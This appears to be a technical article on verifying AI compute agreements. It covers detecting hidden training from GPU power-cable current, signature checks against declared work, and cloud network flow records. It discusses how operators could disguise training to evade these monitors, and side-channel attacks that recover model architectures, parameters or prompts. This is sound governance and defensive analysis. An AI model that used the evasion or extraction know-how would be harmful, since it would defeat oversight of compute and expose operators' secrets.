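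If so, the updates in these recordings were probably shorter than the ones standard Adam would produce on a chip with enough memory. That would count in the classifier's favour, because shorter updates are harder to detect. But updates in a frontier run would be harder to detect than those in the test, because many chips share the work, and each could take only 6 milliseconds in the earlier 1,024-chip example. A dip of 68% that lasts 6 milliseconds lowers a 20-millisecond average by only about 20%, so the extra rule, with thresholds between 32% and 47%, would have missed it. A chip in a large run may also spend longer at low power while it waits for gradients from other chips, but a single-chip experiment can't show this.

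The researchers also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. For three of the larger models, they reduced the number of small batches per update so that a full cycle would fit in five seconds. A frontier run with ten-second steps would have an update in only about half of its five-second windows, but an inspector could record for longer.

### Other chips and ordinary serving

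Gargiulo and Kulp had only one GPU, and they say it is not yet known whether the method works on other devices. Two cards of the same model differ slightly, and different models can have quite different circuits between the power cable and the chip.

An older experiment with a similar sensor gives some evidence about whether a classifier trained on one GPU works on others. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues put a three-dollar magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and tried to identify which kind of neural-network operation the GPU was running. Their classifier, trained on one GTX 1080 and tested on another in a different computer, labelled 94.5% of the readings correctly. That is close to the 96.8% they got when they trained and tested on the same Titan V, a different model of GPU. The classifier did poorly on older GPUs,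 such as the GTX 960, when it was trained only on newer ones. I therefore expect a classifier to work fairly well on other H200 NVLs, and much less reliably on the next generation.

In many large clusters, the GPUs have no individual power cables to clamp because they are modules on a shared board that distributes the power. An inspector would need a sensor built into the board, or would have to measure the whole server, where the signals from eight GPUs overlap.

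The lack of decode in the recordings is a more serious gap than the lack of a second card. Memory speed limits decode just as it limits the optimizer update, so decode may well look quiet too. A server that alternates between processing prompts and generating text would then alternate between loud and quiet phases, somewhat as a GPU does in training when it alternates between backward passes and updates. None of the recordings contains this pattern. In Kimpson's later test, a forest trained on the ordinary recordings labelled 2.4% of pure prefill windows and no pure decode windows as training. This is encouraging, but the result came from one very small model, and a busy chatbot server mixes prefill and decode.

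### A probe or the chip's own counters?

The probe's main advantage is that the operator can't fake its readings in software, as they could with NVML. To fool the probe, the operator has to change what the GPU physically does, which usually slows training. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the research funding site Manifund, describes an NVML classifier whose developer is moving to hardware sensors for this reason.

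This method requires physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor continuously on site and protect the equipment from tampering. The hardware is not very expensive. Meilhaus lists this series of probes at about €1,070, though a fast digitizer costs extra, and the results at low sampling rates suggest that something much cheaper might work. Protecting thousands of sensors inside someone else's data centre seems a much bigger problem than buying them.

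The probe also gives only one signal, compared with NVML's nine, and can't measure memory use, temperature or even average power. A cloud provider that controls its own servers has little reason to prefer it. An inspector with access to both could use the probe to check the counters, since NVML readings that show an idle GPU can't be right if the current is fluctuating strongly.

### What else the current reveals

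An operator has good reason to worry about what an inspector could learn from the recordings. Maia and colleagues set out to show that a spy could steal the design of a neural network. From the magnetic signal of a single query, their program worked out the sequence of layers, then estimated the size and settings of each. It recovered the sequence of operations exactly in 40 of 64 test networks. When the researchers rebuilt seven well-known image classifiers from the signals and trained them, the copies were about as accurate as the originals. The spy would need to know the input size and have a similar GPU to practise on.

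That sensor took 47,000 readings a second, only slightly more than the lowest rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked, so an inspector can't protect the operator's secrets just by sampling slowly. However, Maia and colleagues say a slower sensor would struggle to capture the shortest operations, and they tested image and recurrent networks, not language models. The sampling rates that allow classification and those that expose secrets may therefore overlap less than they appear to.

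They also found that the signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, and hardly at all on the values being processed. Measurements from a power cable would then reveal a model's architecture but not its parameters or its users' prompts. Extracting parameters has so far required much more detailed measurements. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted parameters of a two-layer image network from the tensor cores of a small GPU for embedded devices, using a probe right above the exposed chip and 20 billion readings a second, about 2,000 times as many as Gargiulo and Kulp took. *BarraCUDA* had done something similar with convolutional networks on the same family of devices. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that the billions of parameters in a large model make extraction hard, but point out that a thief who already has the public base model would need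 only the small matrices added in low-rank fine-tuning.

These attacks are improving quickly. Horvath and colleagues also detected signals from a language model on a consumer GPU from a metre away, through glass, though they describe this part as exploratory. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recovered network architectures from several metres away. Their accuracy for the layer structure reached 97.6%, according to Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna*. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes attacks that extract users' prompts and the model's output from language models on small devices. An operator might reasonably refuse to hand over raw recordings today because of what someone could extract from them in five years.

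A sealed system like the one suggested earlier for detailed counters could avoid this problem by letting out only the labels. At 16 bits per reading, the full signal from one probe is about 156 million bits per second, and even the slowest version is about 600,000. A label every five seconds takes a few bits. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that affordable shielding and filtering could limit hidden leaks from a server rack to around a few thousand bits per second. If the probe and classifier were inside such a rack, a dishonest inspector couldn't smuggle out the signal as it was recorded, though a device that stored the signal could still leak it slowly. The operator and the inspector would both have to trust the device, but that is easier to arrange than trust in the GPU's own counters, because they could examine a simple instrument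 together before it is installed.

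## Checking declared work against recorded current

The classifiers in the last two sections learned to identify training from labelled examples, so they may fail on training that doesn't resemble those examples. An inspector could instead have the operator declare what a chip does, record the chip's current during that work, and later flag any current that differs from the recording. This method, called a signature check, needs good recordings of everything the operator is allowed to run, but no examples of training.

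Security researchers used similar comparisons long before anyone applied them to AI. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) describes ConFirm, a tool that checks for malicious changes to a device's firmware. Its users first run the genuine firmware and record the usual counter values at several points in the code. These values should be very consistent because firmware normally runs the same code every time, whereas a server that answers users' questions is much less repetitive.

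### Who makes the recordings

Scher and Thiergart suggested signature checks for AI chips because they expected a general classifier to work poorly against a state. The state might use different chips, software and models from those in the classifier's training data, and could tolerate slower training in order to disguise it. Far fewer disguises would work if the current had to look like one particular piece of declared work, rather than just unlike training.

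In their scheme, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code. They confirm that the chips are running, for example, an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s, and record power or network traffic while it runs. After that, they need only compare new measurements with the recorded ones. If the two stop matching, the inspectors look at the code again and either find a violation or add a new kind of permitted work to their recordings.

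Inspectors could protect some secrets by making their recordings with harmless questions, since a model should draw power in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. But they would still see the code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a while, with limited contact with their home country.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a variant in which inspectors run the declared work on their own similar chips, or predict its signature by modelling how a chip would execute it. The inspectors would then count the operator's chip-hours that have an expected signature. If few hours are left over, they are too few for a large undeclared project. Nobody has to supervise a recording session on the operator's chips, but the signatures have to carry over from one set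 of chips to another. The inspectors' chips could also contain hidden modifications if the manufacturer is working with the operator.

A signature match only shows that the current looks like the declared work. It cannot alone confirm that the work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) makes the same point about power meters in general. Baker and colleagues would check separately that the declared work took place, for example by re-running random parts of it.

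### Scoring how unusual the current is

In November 2026, Kimpson, of the University of Melbourne, published a test of a signature check on current, the first he could find. He used one H200 NVL and the same type of probe as the classifier experiment in the last section, and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle. The other runs contained ordinary training, training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways, and non-AI work such as matrix multiplication.

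His program cuts the recordings into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each, none of which depends on the overall strength of the signal. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is. To build one tree of the forest, the program takes a random sample of declared windows, picks a feature at random, and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It splits the resulting groups in the same way, again and again, to separate the windows from one another. A typical window has many close neighbours, so it takes a lot of random splits to isolate it. An unusual window takes only a few. The score depends on the average number of splits over 500 trees:

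score = 2^(−average number of splits / c)

The constant c is the average for random data and depends on the sample size. It is about 10.2 for 256 windows, the default in the software Kimpson used. A window that takes ten splits to isolate therefore scores about 0.5, and one that takes five scores about 0.71.

Kimpson built the forest from 680 windows of declared work, half of them decode and a quarter each prefill and idle. He then scored 340 windows of decode and idle from a later day and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores, 0.629, which corresponds to about seven splits. Neither set contained training.

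For continuous monitoring, a new five-second window starts every second. An alarm begins when the check flags three out of five consecutive windows and ends after five unflagged windows in a row. This rule gives less protection against false alarms than it seems to, because the windows overlap. A single odd second of current appears in five consecutive windows, which is enough to raise an alarm.

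### Detection and false alarms

The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, whether or not the training was disguised. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings in which 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, interrupted declared inference. He excluded four episodes that the recording had cut short, and the check detected the other 188. That count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on, probably from an earlier episode. Among the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. At least two seconds of that delay is unavoidable, because the check needs three windows that start a second apart.

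The choice of threshold and alarm rule made little difference. Kimpson varied the threshold between the 90th and 99th percentiles and the alarm rule from two windows out of three to five out of five. Every version detected all 188 episodes, with at most two false alarms on decode and four on idle.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. The check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. Only 28.5 minutes were decode, and none were prefill. Seeing no alarms in 28.5 minutes is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day from one busy chip. Showing that the rate is low enough for a large cluster would require many more hours of recordings from a working service.

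The margin between declared work and training was also thin. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and training and non-AI windows from 0.66 to 0.71. In the disguised run that came closest to declared work, the lowest score was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. The top of that range is only 0.017 below the disguised run's lowest score, a difference of less than half a split per tree.

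Kimpson measured most of the window-by-window detection rates on recordings he had used while developing the method. He did not train the forest on windows from those recordings, but he could have made design choices that happened to suit them. The 188 episodes are better evidence because they come from a day he set aside for testing.

### Loud and silent failures

Suppose an operator declares decode and idle, but the inspectors forget to record an idle chip. Kimpson tested this case by using only decode recordings to build the forest and set the threshold. The check was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure. The check is useless until the inspectors make the missing recording, but the alarm lets them see that something is wrong.

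In another test, he kept the forest built from decode alone but set the threshold with both decode and idle. A forest built without idle recordings gives idle windows high scores. Since these were half of the windows used to set the threshold, they raised it from 0.569 to 0.786. The check stopped raising alarms on idle, but it also missed all 188 training episodes. It raised no alarms on decode either, so on declared work it looked the same as a working check. An honest inspector could cause this silent failure by leaving a recording out of the forest but not out of the threshold data.

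An inspector can expose this mistake with a positive control, which means running known training and confirming that the check flags it. The working check flagged every window of ordinary training, while the broken one flagged 0.17%. A check that passes this control may still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so Kimpson recommends controls that are as close to the declared work as the hidden training they represent. Inspectors therefore need examples of training to test the check, though not to build it.

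The reference recordings must not include any training, or the check may accept training as declared work. Kimpson likens this to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors can compare a warhead with a template but must first establish that the template is genuine.

### How long a recording stays useful

The signature of decode was stable over five days. Kimpson recorded it in five runs, and the check flagged only the first window of each, 5 of 850 windows in total. Three of the runs were part of the reference, but the check also flagged just 0.6% of windows in the other two.

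A reference built from a short recording on a single day worked badly, however. Kimpson built one from ten windows of decode, spread over about four minutes of one run. On average, it wrongly flagged 11% of the remaining windows from the same run and 29% of decode windows from other days. This test used a different flagging rule, so its error rates aren't directly comparable with those of the full check, but it still suggests that inspectors should record the same work on several days.

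The share of windows flagged varied more between days for idle than for decode. The check flagged 9% of idle windows on the day that set the threshold, but only 0.1% on the day before. The equipment may have contributed to this. The digitizer had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate, so they appeared in the recording as false, slower fluctuations. In training, these false fluctuations added at most 0.32% to the signal's variance, but on an idle chip, which draws little current, they may have been up to 13 times as large as the real signal. Because idle windows largely determined the threshold, better equipment could change it, and Kimpson didn't test by how much.

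### Signature check or classifier?

Kimpson also trained a classifier of the kind used in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* on labelled recordings from his GPU. These included the declared work, which made the test as favourable to the classifier as possible. He tested the classifier on each kind of disguised training after leaving that kind out of the training data. It still flagged every window of disguised training in all groups but one, where it flagged 76% of windows in the worst run.

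| | Signature check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings it needs | Declared work only | Declared work, training and non-AI work |
| Decode windows wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| False alarms in 28.5 minutes of decode | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms in 8.35 hours of idle | 1 | 0 |
| Share of time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | 99.8% | 0% |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work is undeclared | The work is training |

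The false alarm counts don't show which method is better. If the signature check's true alarm rate on decode were the same as the classifier's measured rate, the check would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 28.5 minutes. On idle, the classifier did slightly better.

A classifier can badly misclassify declared work that was missing from its training data. When Kimpson trained one on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, including those of disguised training runs, it labelled all of his prefill windows as training. The version from the last section, trained without the disguised recordings, rarely made this mistake but missed one of the three disguised runs in this test entirely. An inspector could not have predicted either result from the training data. Both methods therefore need recordings of the work an operator is allowed to do, so the classifier's advantage in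 convenience is smaller than it appears.

The last two rows of the table matter more for choosing between them. An alarm from the signature check doesn't mean the chip is training. Training and matrix multiplication get about the same scores, probably because the forest chooses its split values from within the range of the declared work. Once a window is outside that range, being further outside hardly changes its score. The check also flagged every window of a run that did all the work of training but discarded each update, so the model never changed.

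If a rule forbids only training, an alarm set off by an undeclared weather simulation is false, because the operator has not broken the rule. But an agreement could require operators to declare everything they run, which would make the undeclared simulation a breach. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, as a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. A classifier seems better for a cloud provider whose customers run many kinds of workloads without saying what they are, while a signature check is more suitable for an inspected site that offers a few steady services. At such a site, a classifier could still help inspectors decide which alarms to investigate first.

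### When the declared work changes every week

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors would need to see code again whenever an operator introduces work with a new signature. They hope this will be manageable because a large share of AI chips will probably run a small number of popular models. But the operator of a popular model has good reasons to keep changing it. A new version, a different numerical precision or a more efficient way of grouping requests could each change the current.

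Making the recordings would take little time. Kimpson's declared runs for the reference lasted about 14 minutes each, so an operator with ten models could record decode and prefill for all of them on three different days in about 14 hours of chip time. Most of the effort would go into establishing what each of those 60 runs is executing. If the models change every week, inspectors would have to repeat this every week, and their temporary access to the code would become more or less permanent, which would remove one of the main reasons for using a signature check.

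Timing is also a problem. If a reference takes three days to record and a new version comes out every seven days, each version must either wait for its reference or run without a complete one for nearly half the week. The operator would not want to delay every release, and the inspectors would not want to ignore alarms for three days a week.

Inspectors could save time by treating similar versions of a workload as the same work, but nobody knows how similar they have to be. Kimpson found that a reference without prefill flagged all prefill, whereas a single forest could accept decode, prefill and idle if its reference data included all three. He didn't test different models, batch sizes or prompt lengths. Scher and Thiergart leave open whether a model running on 16 chips would match a recording of the same model on 128.

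A larger reference may also weaken the check. Each new kind of declared work adds to the range of current that the check accepts, and with just three kinds, training already scored only slightly higher than declared work. Kimpson didn't test how performance changes as the reference grows. The problem would be worse for an operator who is allowed to do some training, such as fine-tuning small models, because the reference would have to include it. The check might then accept forbidden training that looks similar on a single chip. The check makes most sense for chips that the operator has declared for inference only and whose software rarely changes.

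### From a tiny model to a production service

Kimpson's model is so small that its decode signature may have a different physical cause from a large model's. With 16-bit numbers, its parameters take up 336 MB, which an H200 can read in 0.07 milliseconds. Software overhead could easily take longer than that for each token, so the "decode" signature in Kimpson's recordings may partly come from a GPU waiting for instructions. A 70-billion-parameter model at the same precision takes 29 milliseconds to read, so memory speed would be the main limit.

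Gargiulo and Kulp used models about 24 to 125 times as large but did not record decode. Neither experiment shows what the current looks like when a large model generates text, or how easily a signature check could distinguish text generation from training.

A production service also mixes prefill and decode, which Kimpson recorded separately. If the mixture looks unlike either one alone, a check built from the separate recordings would keep raising false alarms. Inspectors could fix that by recording the mixture, but they would have to record quiet hours as well as busy ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated several of the complications of real serving in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their simulation, requests join and leave a batch at every step, prompts arrive at random times and cause short bursts of power, and the load on a mixture-of-experts model depends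 on what users ask. They chose the size of these effects, so the simulation can't settle how much real serving varies.

Measurements of one chip also can't show what happens when thousands work together. Kimpson didn't test one probe across several GPUs or measure the communication between them. Scher and Thiergart proposed using network traffic as well as power, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for several independent measurements because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. Traffic may be especially useful here because ordinary inference has no gradient exchange.

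## Traffic between chips in production clusters

A cloud provider can look for gradient exchanges without accessing its customers' chips. Chips in different servers exchange data through the provider's switches, and many providers already record that traffic to find network faults. Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built LLMPrism, which reconstructs training jobs from these records. It has run since October 2024 on a production platform with hundreds of internal users and partner organizations.

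They built it to find out why customers' training jobs slow down. The provider knows which servers each customer rents, but not how many jobs run on them or how each job divides its work, because customers keep that information private. Ordinary profiling tools could show those details, but customers would have to build them into their own software, and one such tool slows some jobs by 5%.

### From flow records to a timeline

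The platform's switches copy parts of the passing packets to a separate server, which turns them into flow records. Each record gives a transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination, and the switches it passed through.

LLMPrism first groups chips into jobs. Each chip starts in its own group, and LLMPrism merges two groups whenever a record shows traffic between them. This works for training because chips exchange data only with others in the same job. But one job can still end up as several groups, because chips in the same server exchange data over internal links, where the switches can't record it. LLMPrism therefore also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

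Next, LLMPrism divides each job's traffic into training steps. The gaps between transfers are short within a step and longer between steps. It finds the boundaries with change-point detection, a statistical method that estimates, after each new gap, the probability that the pattern has just changed. It marks a boundary when this probability exceeds 95%.

LLMPrism then identifies which of two kinds of traffic between servers each pair of chips is exchanging. In pipeline parallelism, each server holds some of the model's layers, passes activations to the next server, and later passes gradients back. These transfers are all the same size. The other kind, gradient synchronization between copies of the model, usually involves flows of several sizes because the software breaks up a large amount of data. LLMPrism counts the distinct sizes in each step and uses the most common count, so that a few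 lost packets don't change the result. It labels the pair as pipeline traffic if that count is one and as gradient traffic otherwise.

Some gradient traffic uses equal-sized pieces and would get the wrong label. Gradient exchanges connect whole groups of chips, and LLMPrism uses this to correct many of these errors. If chip X synchronizes gradients with Y, and Y with Z, then any traffic between X and Z must also be gradient traffic.

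Finally, LLMPrism draws a timeline for each chip. The end of the gradient traffic marks the end of a step, and LLMPrism treats the gaps between transfers as computation.

### A cluster of eight chips

Suppose four servers, A to D, have two chips each. Server A holds the first half of a model's layers and B holds the second half, while C and D hold another copy in the same way. The two chips in each server share the work on every layer. Here are some invented records for chip A1:

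| Start of transfer | From and to | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | A1 to B1 | 64 MB |
| 0.9 s | A1 to B1 | 64 MB |
| 1.8 s | B1 to A1 | 64 MB |
| 2.7 s | B1 to A1 | 64 MB |
| 3.5 s | A1 to C1 | 500 MB |
| 3.6 s | A1 to C1 | 500 MB |
| 3.7 s | A1 to C1 | 180 MB |
| 4.4 s | A1 to B1 | 64 MB |

The traffic puts chips A1, B1 and C1 in one group, and D1 joins them because it exchanges gradients with B1. The other four chips form a second group in the same way. No record connects the two groups, but both use servers A, B, C and D, so LLMPrism merges them into one eight-chip job.

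The gaps between transfers from A1 to B1 are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 seconds, then 1.7 seconds before the next step begins. These transfers are all 64 MB, so this is pipeline traffic. Transfers between A1 and C1 come in two sizes, so A1 and C1 are synchronizing gradients. If the last gradient transfer of the next step starts at 7.7 seconds, the step takes four seconds.

If the software had split the gradients into two pieces of 590 MB, LLMPrism would have mislabelled A1 and C1 as a pipeline pair. It could correct this error if a third copy of the model connected the two chips through other gradient pairs, but not with only two copies. LLMPrism would also wrongly report a single job if the four chips numbered 1 were running one job and the four numbered 2 another, because the same pairs would exchange data.

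### What the 100% means

Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping on an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs. LLMPrism identified 19 training jobs from one minute of flow records, and the researchers checked these by hand with the customers. They also tested the traffic labels on five 1,024-GPU jobs with known settings. LLMPrism labelled every pair correctly from one minute of records. Without the final correction, accuracy was 96.0% with one minute of records and 99.6% with ten.

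They also compared a timeline with measurements from inside one 1,024-GPU job and found an error of less than 0.3%, or under 12 milliseconds in a four-second step. These results are very good, but they come from one cluster, five jobs and one job respectively. The researchers couldn't check most customers' jobs because of privacy rules.

The larger limitation is that the platform was known to run training. LLMPrism groups and reconstructs jobs on that assumption, and the researchers did not test whether it can tell training from inference or scientific computing. The 100% result therefore has the same limitation as the accuracies from the MIT records, where every labelled job was training.

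If LLMPrism received records from a chatbot service, it would still group the chips and label each pair as pipeline or gradient traffic, because it has no third label. Transfers whose size depends on the length of users' prompts would have many sizes, so LLMPrism would probably label them as gradient traffic.

The reconstructed timeline might be enough to correct this. Each training step takes about the same time and moves the same amount of gradient data, while a chatbot's traffic depends on its users. LLMPrism already raises an alert when a step's duration is more than three standard deviations from the average, so a job with no consistent step would stand out. But this is only a suggestion for an experiment. Searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that classifies workloads as training, inference or scientific computing from their network traffic. The available evidence is separate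 measurements and simulations of each kind of traffic, mostly by people trying to make networks faster.

### Training traffic

Meta and Alibaba both described training networks in 2024 that were designed to handle unusually large transfers. Ordinary data centres assign each connection to one of several parallel paths more or less at random. This works well for thousands of small transfers, but two huge ones can land on the same path while others go unused. According to Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ARK*, both companies kept random assignment but had to work around these collisions, Meta partly by planning routes centrally and Alibaba by rebuilding the network's layout. *RDMACell* (2026) still describes language-model training traffic as bursts of very large flows.

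More recent measurements come from SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, report the peak traffic of two large jobs from a project that continued the training of 70-billion-parameter models:

| | 64 servers | 32 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak traffic per network port | 22.6 GB/s | 18.9 GB/s on six ports, about 8 GB/s on two |
| Traffic per GPU on links inside the server | 502 GB/s | 114.5 GB/s |

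Each GPU has its own network port, so the network carried about 4% of the first job's traffic and 12% of the second's. These shares are rough because the network figures are averages over about a minute, while the others are readings from a single moment. The shares agree fairly well with *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025), which models several ways of dividing up training and estimates that 80% to 100% of the traffic stays inside servers.

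The one-minute averages also hide how traffic rises and falls during each step. A minute contains about 15 four-second steps, so a cluster that exchanges gradients in short bursts looks the same as one that sends data steadily. LLMPrism needs records of individual transfers, so a provider that keeps only one-minute totals would have to collect more detailed data before using it.

Totals for a whole switch can also mix traffic from different jobs. Konishi and colleagues couldn't assign the switches' byte counts to individual jobs, and a six-server job running nearby inflated the counts during the 32-server job. A classifier needs data showing which chips communicated with each other.

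The gradient burst may also be a smaller part of the traffic than LLMPrism suggests. Jiang and colleagues write that gradient synchronization moves far more data than the pipeline does. But when Konishi and colleagues profiled a 32-server benchmark run of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, pipeline transfers took up 91% of one GPU's communication time and the gradient all-reduce only 4%.

Communication time can include waiting, so it doesn't measure bytes. But a rough calculation also suggests that the pipeline sent more data than the gradient exchange in this run. The run had 16 pipeline stages, and each GPU held six separate groups of layers, so every text went through the stages six times. With GPT-3's hidden size of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, a GPU in the first stage would send about 35 GB of pipeline data and 8 GB of gradients per step. LLMPrism could still separate the two, because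 it uses the variety of transfer sizes rather than the total data sent. An inspector who looked only for the largest transfers could miss the gradient exchange.

Training can also produce mostly small transfers. ByteDance trains the recommendation models behind services such as TikTok with parameter servers, which store the parameters and send them to workers on request. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages in one training workload averaged 20 KB, and 99% were no larger than 50 KB. The same kind of system also runs inference. In both cases many workers fetch parameters from many servers, but only training workers send updates back.

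That difference might show up in flow records as a much larger volume of data travelling towards the parameter servers, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this. These systems already covered tens of thousands of machines in January 2022. They matter to a regulator mainly as a source of false alarms, since the compute thresholds are meant to catch general-purpose models, not recommendation systems.

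### Inference can move as much data

Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, measured the all-reduces that inference needs when several chips share each layer. They used single requests to models with up to 13 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model they tested needs 65 all-reduces for each pass through its layers, so a 128-token reply takes more than 8,000, nearly all of which combine 8 KB of data each. Generating text for 200 users together would increase the message size to about 1.6 MB, which is still tiny compared with a large model's gradients.

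*PRESERVE* (2025) notes that these all-reduces also cross the network when a model is spread over several servers. Switches could then record a constant stream of small exchanges among a fixed set of chips. This pattern is quite different from a gradient exchange every few seconds in training, though a long prompt produces much larger messages.

Running prefill and decode on separate servers is a harder case, and it is now common because the two phases need different hardware. The prefill server has to send the key-value cache over the network before the decode server can continue the reply. Lin and colleagues calculate that a 100,000-token prompt to a 405-billion-parameter model produces a 48 GB cache, which would fill a 400-gigabit link for nearly a second. *Lynx* (2026) reports that a 23.5 GB cache takes about two seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link.

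Coding agents make such transfers frequent. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (Yoon and Yu, 2026) uses a trace of 4,300 coding sessions in which the median context was 66,700 tokens but each turn added only about 1,100. If the system picks a new decode server for the next turn, it has to move the cache for the whole conversation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the cache for the median context is about 22 GB, or 5.5 GB from each of four GPUs. A single coding request can therefore produce as much network traffic per chip as a training step in the earlier 1,024-chip example, where each chip sent about 4.1 GB of gradients per step.

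This makes traffic volume a weaker test for distinguishing training from inference, but the two still differ in when chips exchange data and which chips do so. Cache transfers happen when users or their agents send requests. Yoon and Yu report that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek choose a decode server for each turn based on how busy the servers are. In production data from Alibaba, the least busy decode server in a group changed from one five-minute period to the next 42% of the time. An all-reduce, by contrast, requires a fixed set of participants, so each chip in a training job exchanges data with the same chips until the job stops or someone changes its configuration.

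Better scheduling could make inference traffic look more stable, though. In Yoon and Yu's simulations, a system that tries to reuse existing connections sent 92% of consecutive agent requests to the same decode server. Operators have good reason to reuse connections because it saves time. A classifier that relied on changes in which chips communicate with each other could therefore become less accurate after an ordinary software update.

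The cache transfers also complicate Scher and Thiergart's idea of limiting the bandwidth out of each group of 128 chips. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. But a connection sized for text would be too slow for moving caches. At one megabyte per second, the 22 GB cache would take about six hours to transfer. Operators would have to keep prefill and decode for each conversation within the same group, which is possible but gives them less freedom to balance the load.

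Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. The parts of a layer that process a given token, called experts, are often on other chips, so the chips perform an all-to-all exchange, in which each chip may send data to every other. If the 70-billion-parameter example had eight experts per token in each layer, all on other chips, sending each token's data to the experts and returning the results would move about 21 MB over the links. Training would move about twice as much, because the backward pass repeats the exchange.

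An observer who doesn't know how many tokens the chips are processing can't use that factor of two. Knowing which chips exchange data doesn't help much either, since the group is fixed in both training and inference. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Pignataro, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes inference deployments with hundreds or thousands of accelerators, so the size of the group doesn't reliably distinguish the two. The gradient exchange remains the main difference, but an observer would have to find it in flow records with much more all-to-all traffic than LLMPrism's two labels allow for.

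### Scientific computing

Traffic measurements of scientific codes on modern GPU clusters are even scarcer. Konishi and colleagues ran two standard scientific benchmarks on 784 of SAKURAONE's GPUs but didn't record the traffic. One of the benchmarks, HPCG, repeatedly solves equations on a grid and uses all-reduces.

The calculation's traffic can be estimated from its grid, which had about 56 billion points. Dividing the grid evenly gives each GPU a block of 256 × 512 × 544 points. To update the points at the edges of its block, a GPU needs values from the neighbouring blocks. Each GPU would send roughly 1.1 million eight-byte numbers, or 9 MB, in one exchange on the full grid. The all-reduces that help steer the calculation combine a single eight-byte number from each GPU.

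Grid simulations should therefore be fairly easy to separate from large-scale training, even though both have a regular rhythm and fixed partners. Other scientific codes could be harder. Some turbulence simulations use Fourier transforms that rearrange the entire grid among all the chips, so they may move gigabytes in an all-to-all exchange at every time step, similar to what a mixture-of-experts model does. A fair test of a traffic classifier would have to include such codes as well as simulations that exchange only the edges of a grid.

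The table summarizes how the main kinds of traffic compare. The entry for grid simulation comes from the calculation above.

| Workload | Data moved between servers | Timing | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large language model | Gigabytes per chip in each step | Regular, every few seconds | Fixed for the whole job |
| Training with parameter servers | Many small messages, about 20 KB on average in one case | Repeated fetches and updates | Each worker with many parameter servers |
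| Inference with layers split across servers | Kilobytes to a few megabytes per exchange in decode, more in prefill | Many exchanges per token | Fixed group |
| Inference with separate prefill and decode | Up to tens of gigabytes per request | Follows users' requests | Often change with the load |
| Grid simulation | Megabytes to neighbours, a few bytes in all-reduces | Regular, every time step | Fixed neighbours |

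The most promising sign of training is a fixed set of chips that exchanges gigabytes at regular intervals, with the same total each time. No single column is enough to identify training. Online inference seems unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. Offline inference is a closer match, for example when an operator processes millions of documents of similar length with no users waiting. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to classify because the training chips regularly send updated parameters to the chips that generate text, so flow records may link training and inference as a single job.

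### What the switches can't see

A job that fits in one server sends no training traffic over the network. On SAKURAONE, 77% of jobs used a single server, but they accounted for only 1.8% of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more servers accounted for 73%. Flow records would miss most jobs on such a cluster but very little of its large-scale computing.

As manufacturers link more chips together directly, a provider that records only the ordinary network between systems misses more of the traffic. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) describes a system that joins 384 chips in 48 servers with a special high-speed network. If a training job ran on all 384 chips of one such system, the provider would record none of the traffic between them.

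Larger jobs would still be visible, but their signal would be weaker. Three of these systems have 1,152 chips, enough for 18 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model at 64 chips each. If the copies pass their gradients around a ring, only three of the ring's 18 connections run between systems, so five-sixths of the traffic stays inside them. A run on 60,000 chips would need more than 150 systems, so gradients would have to pass between them. The provider could also collect records from the special network, if its switches support this.

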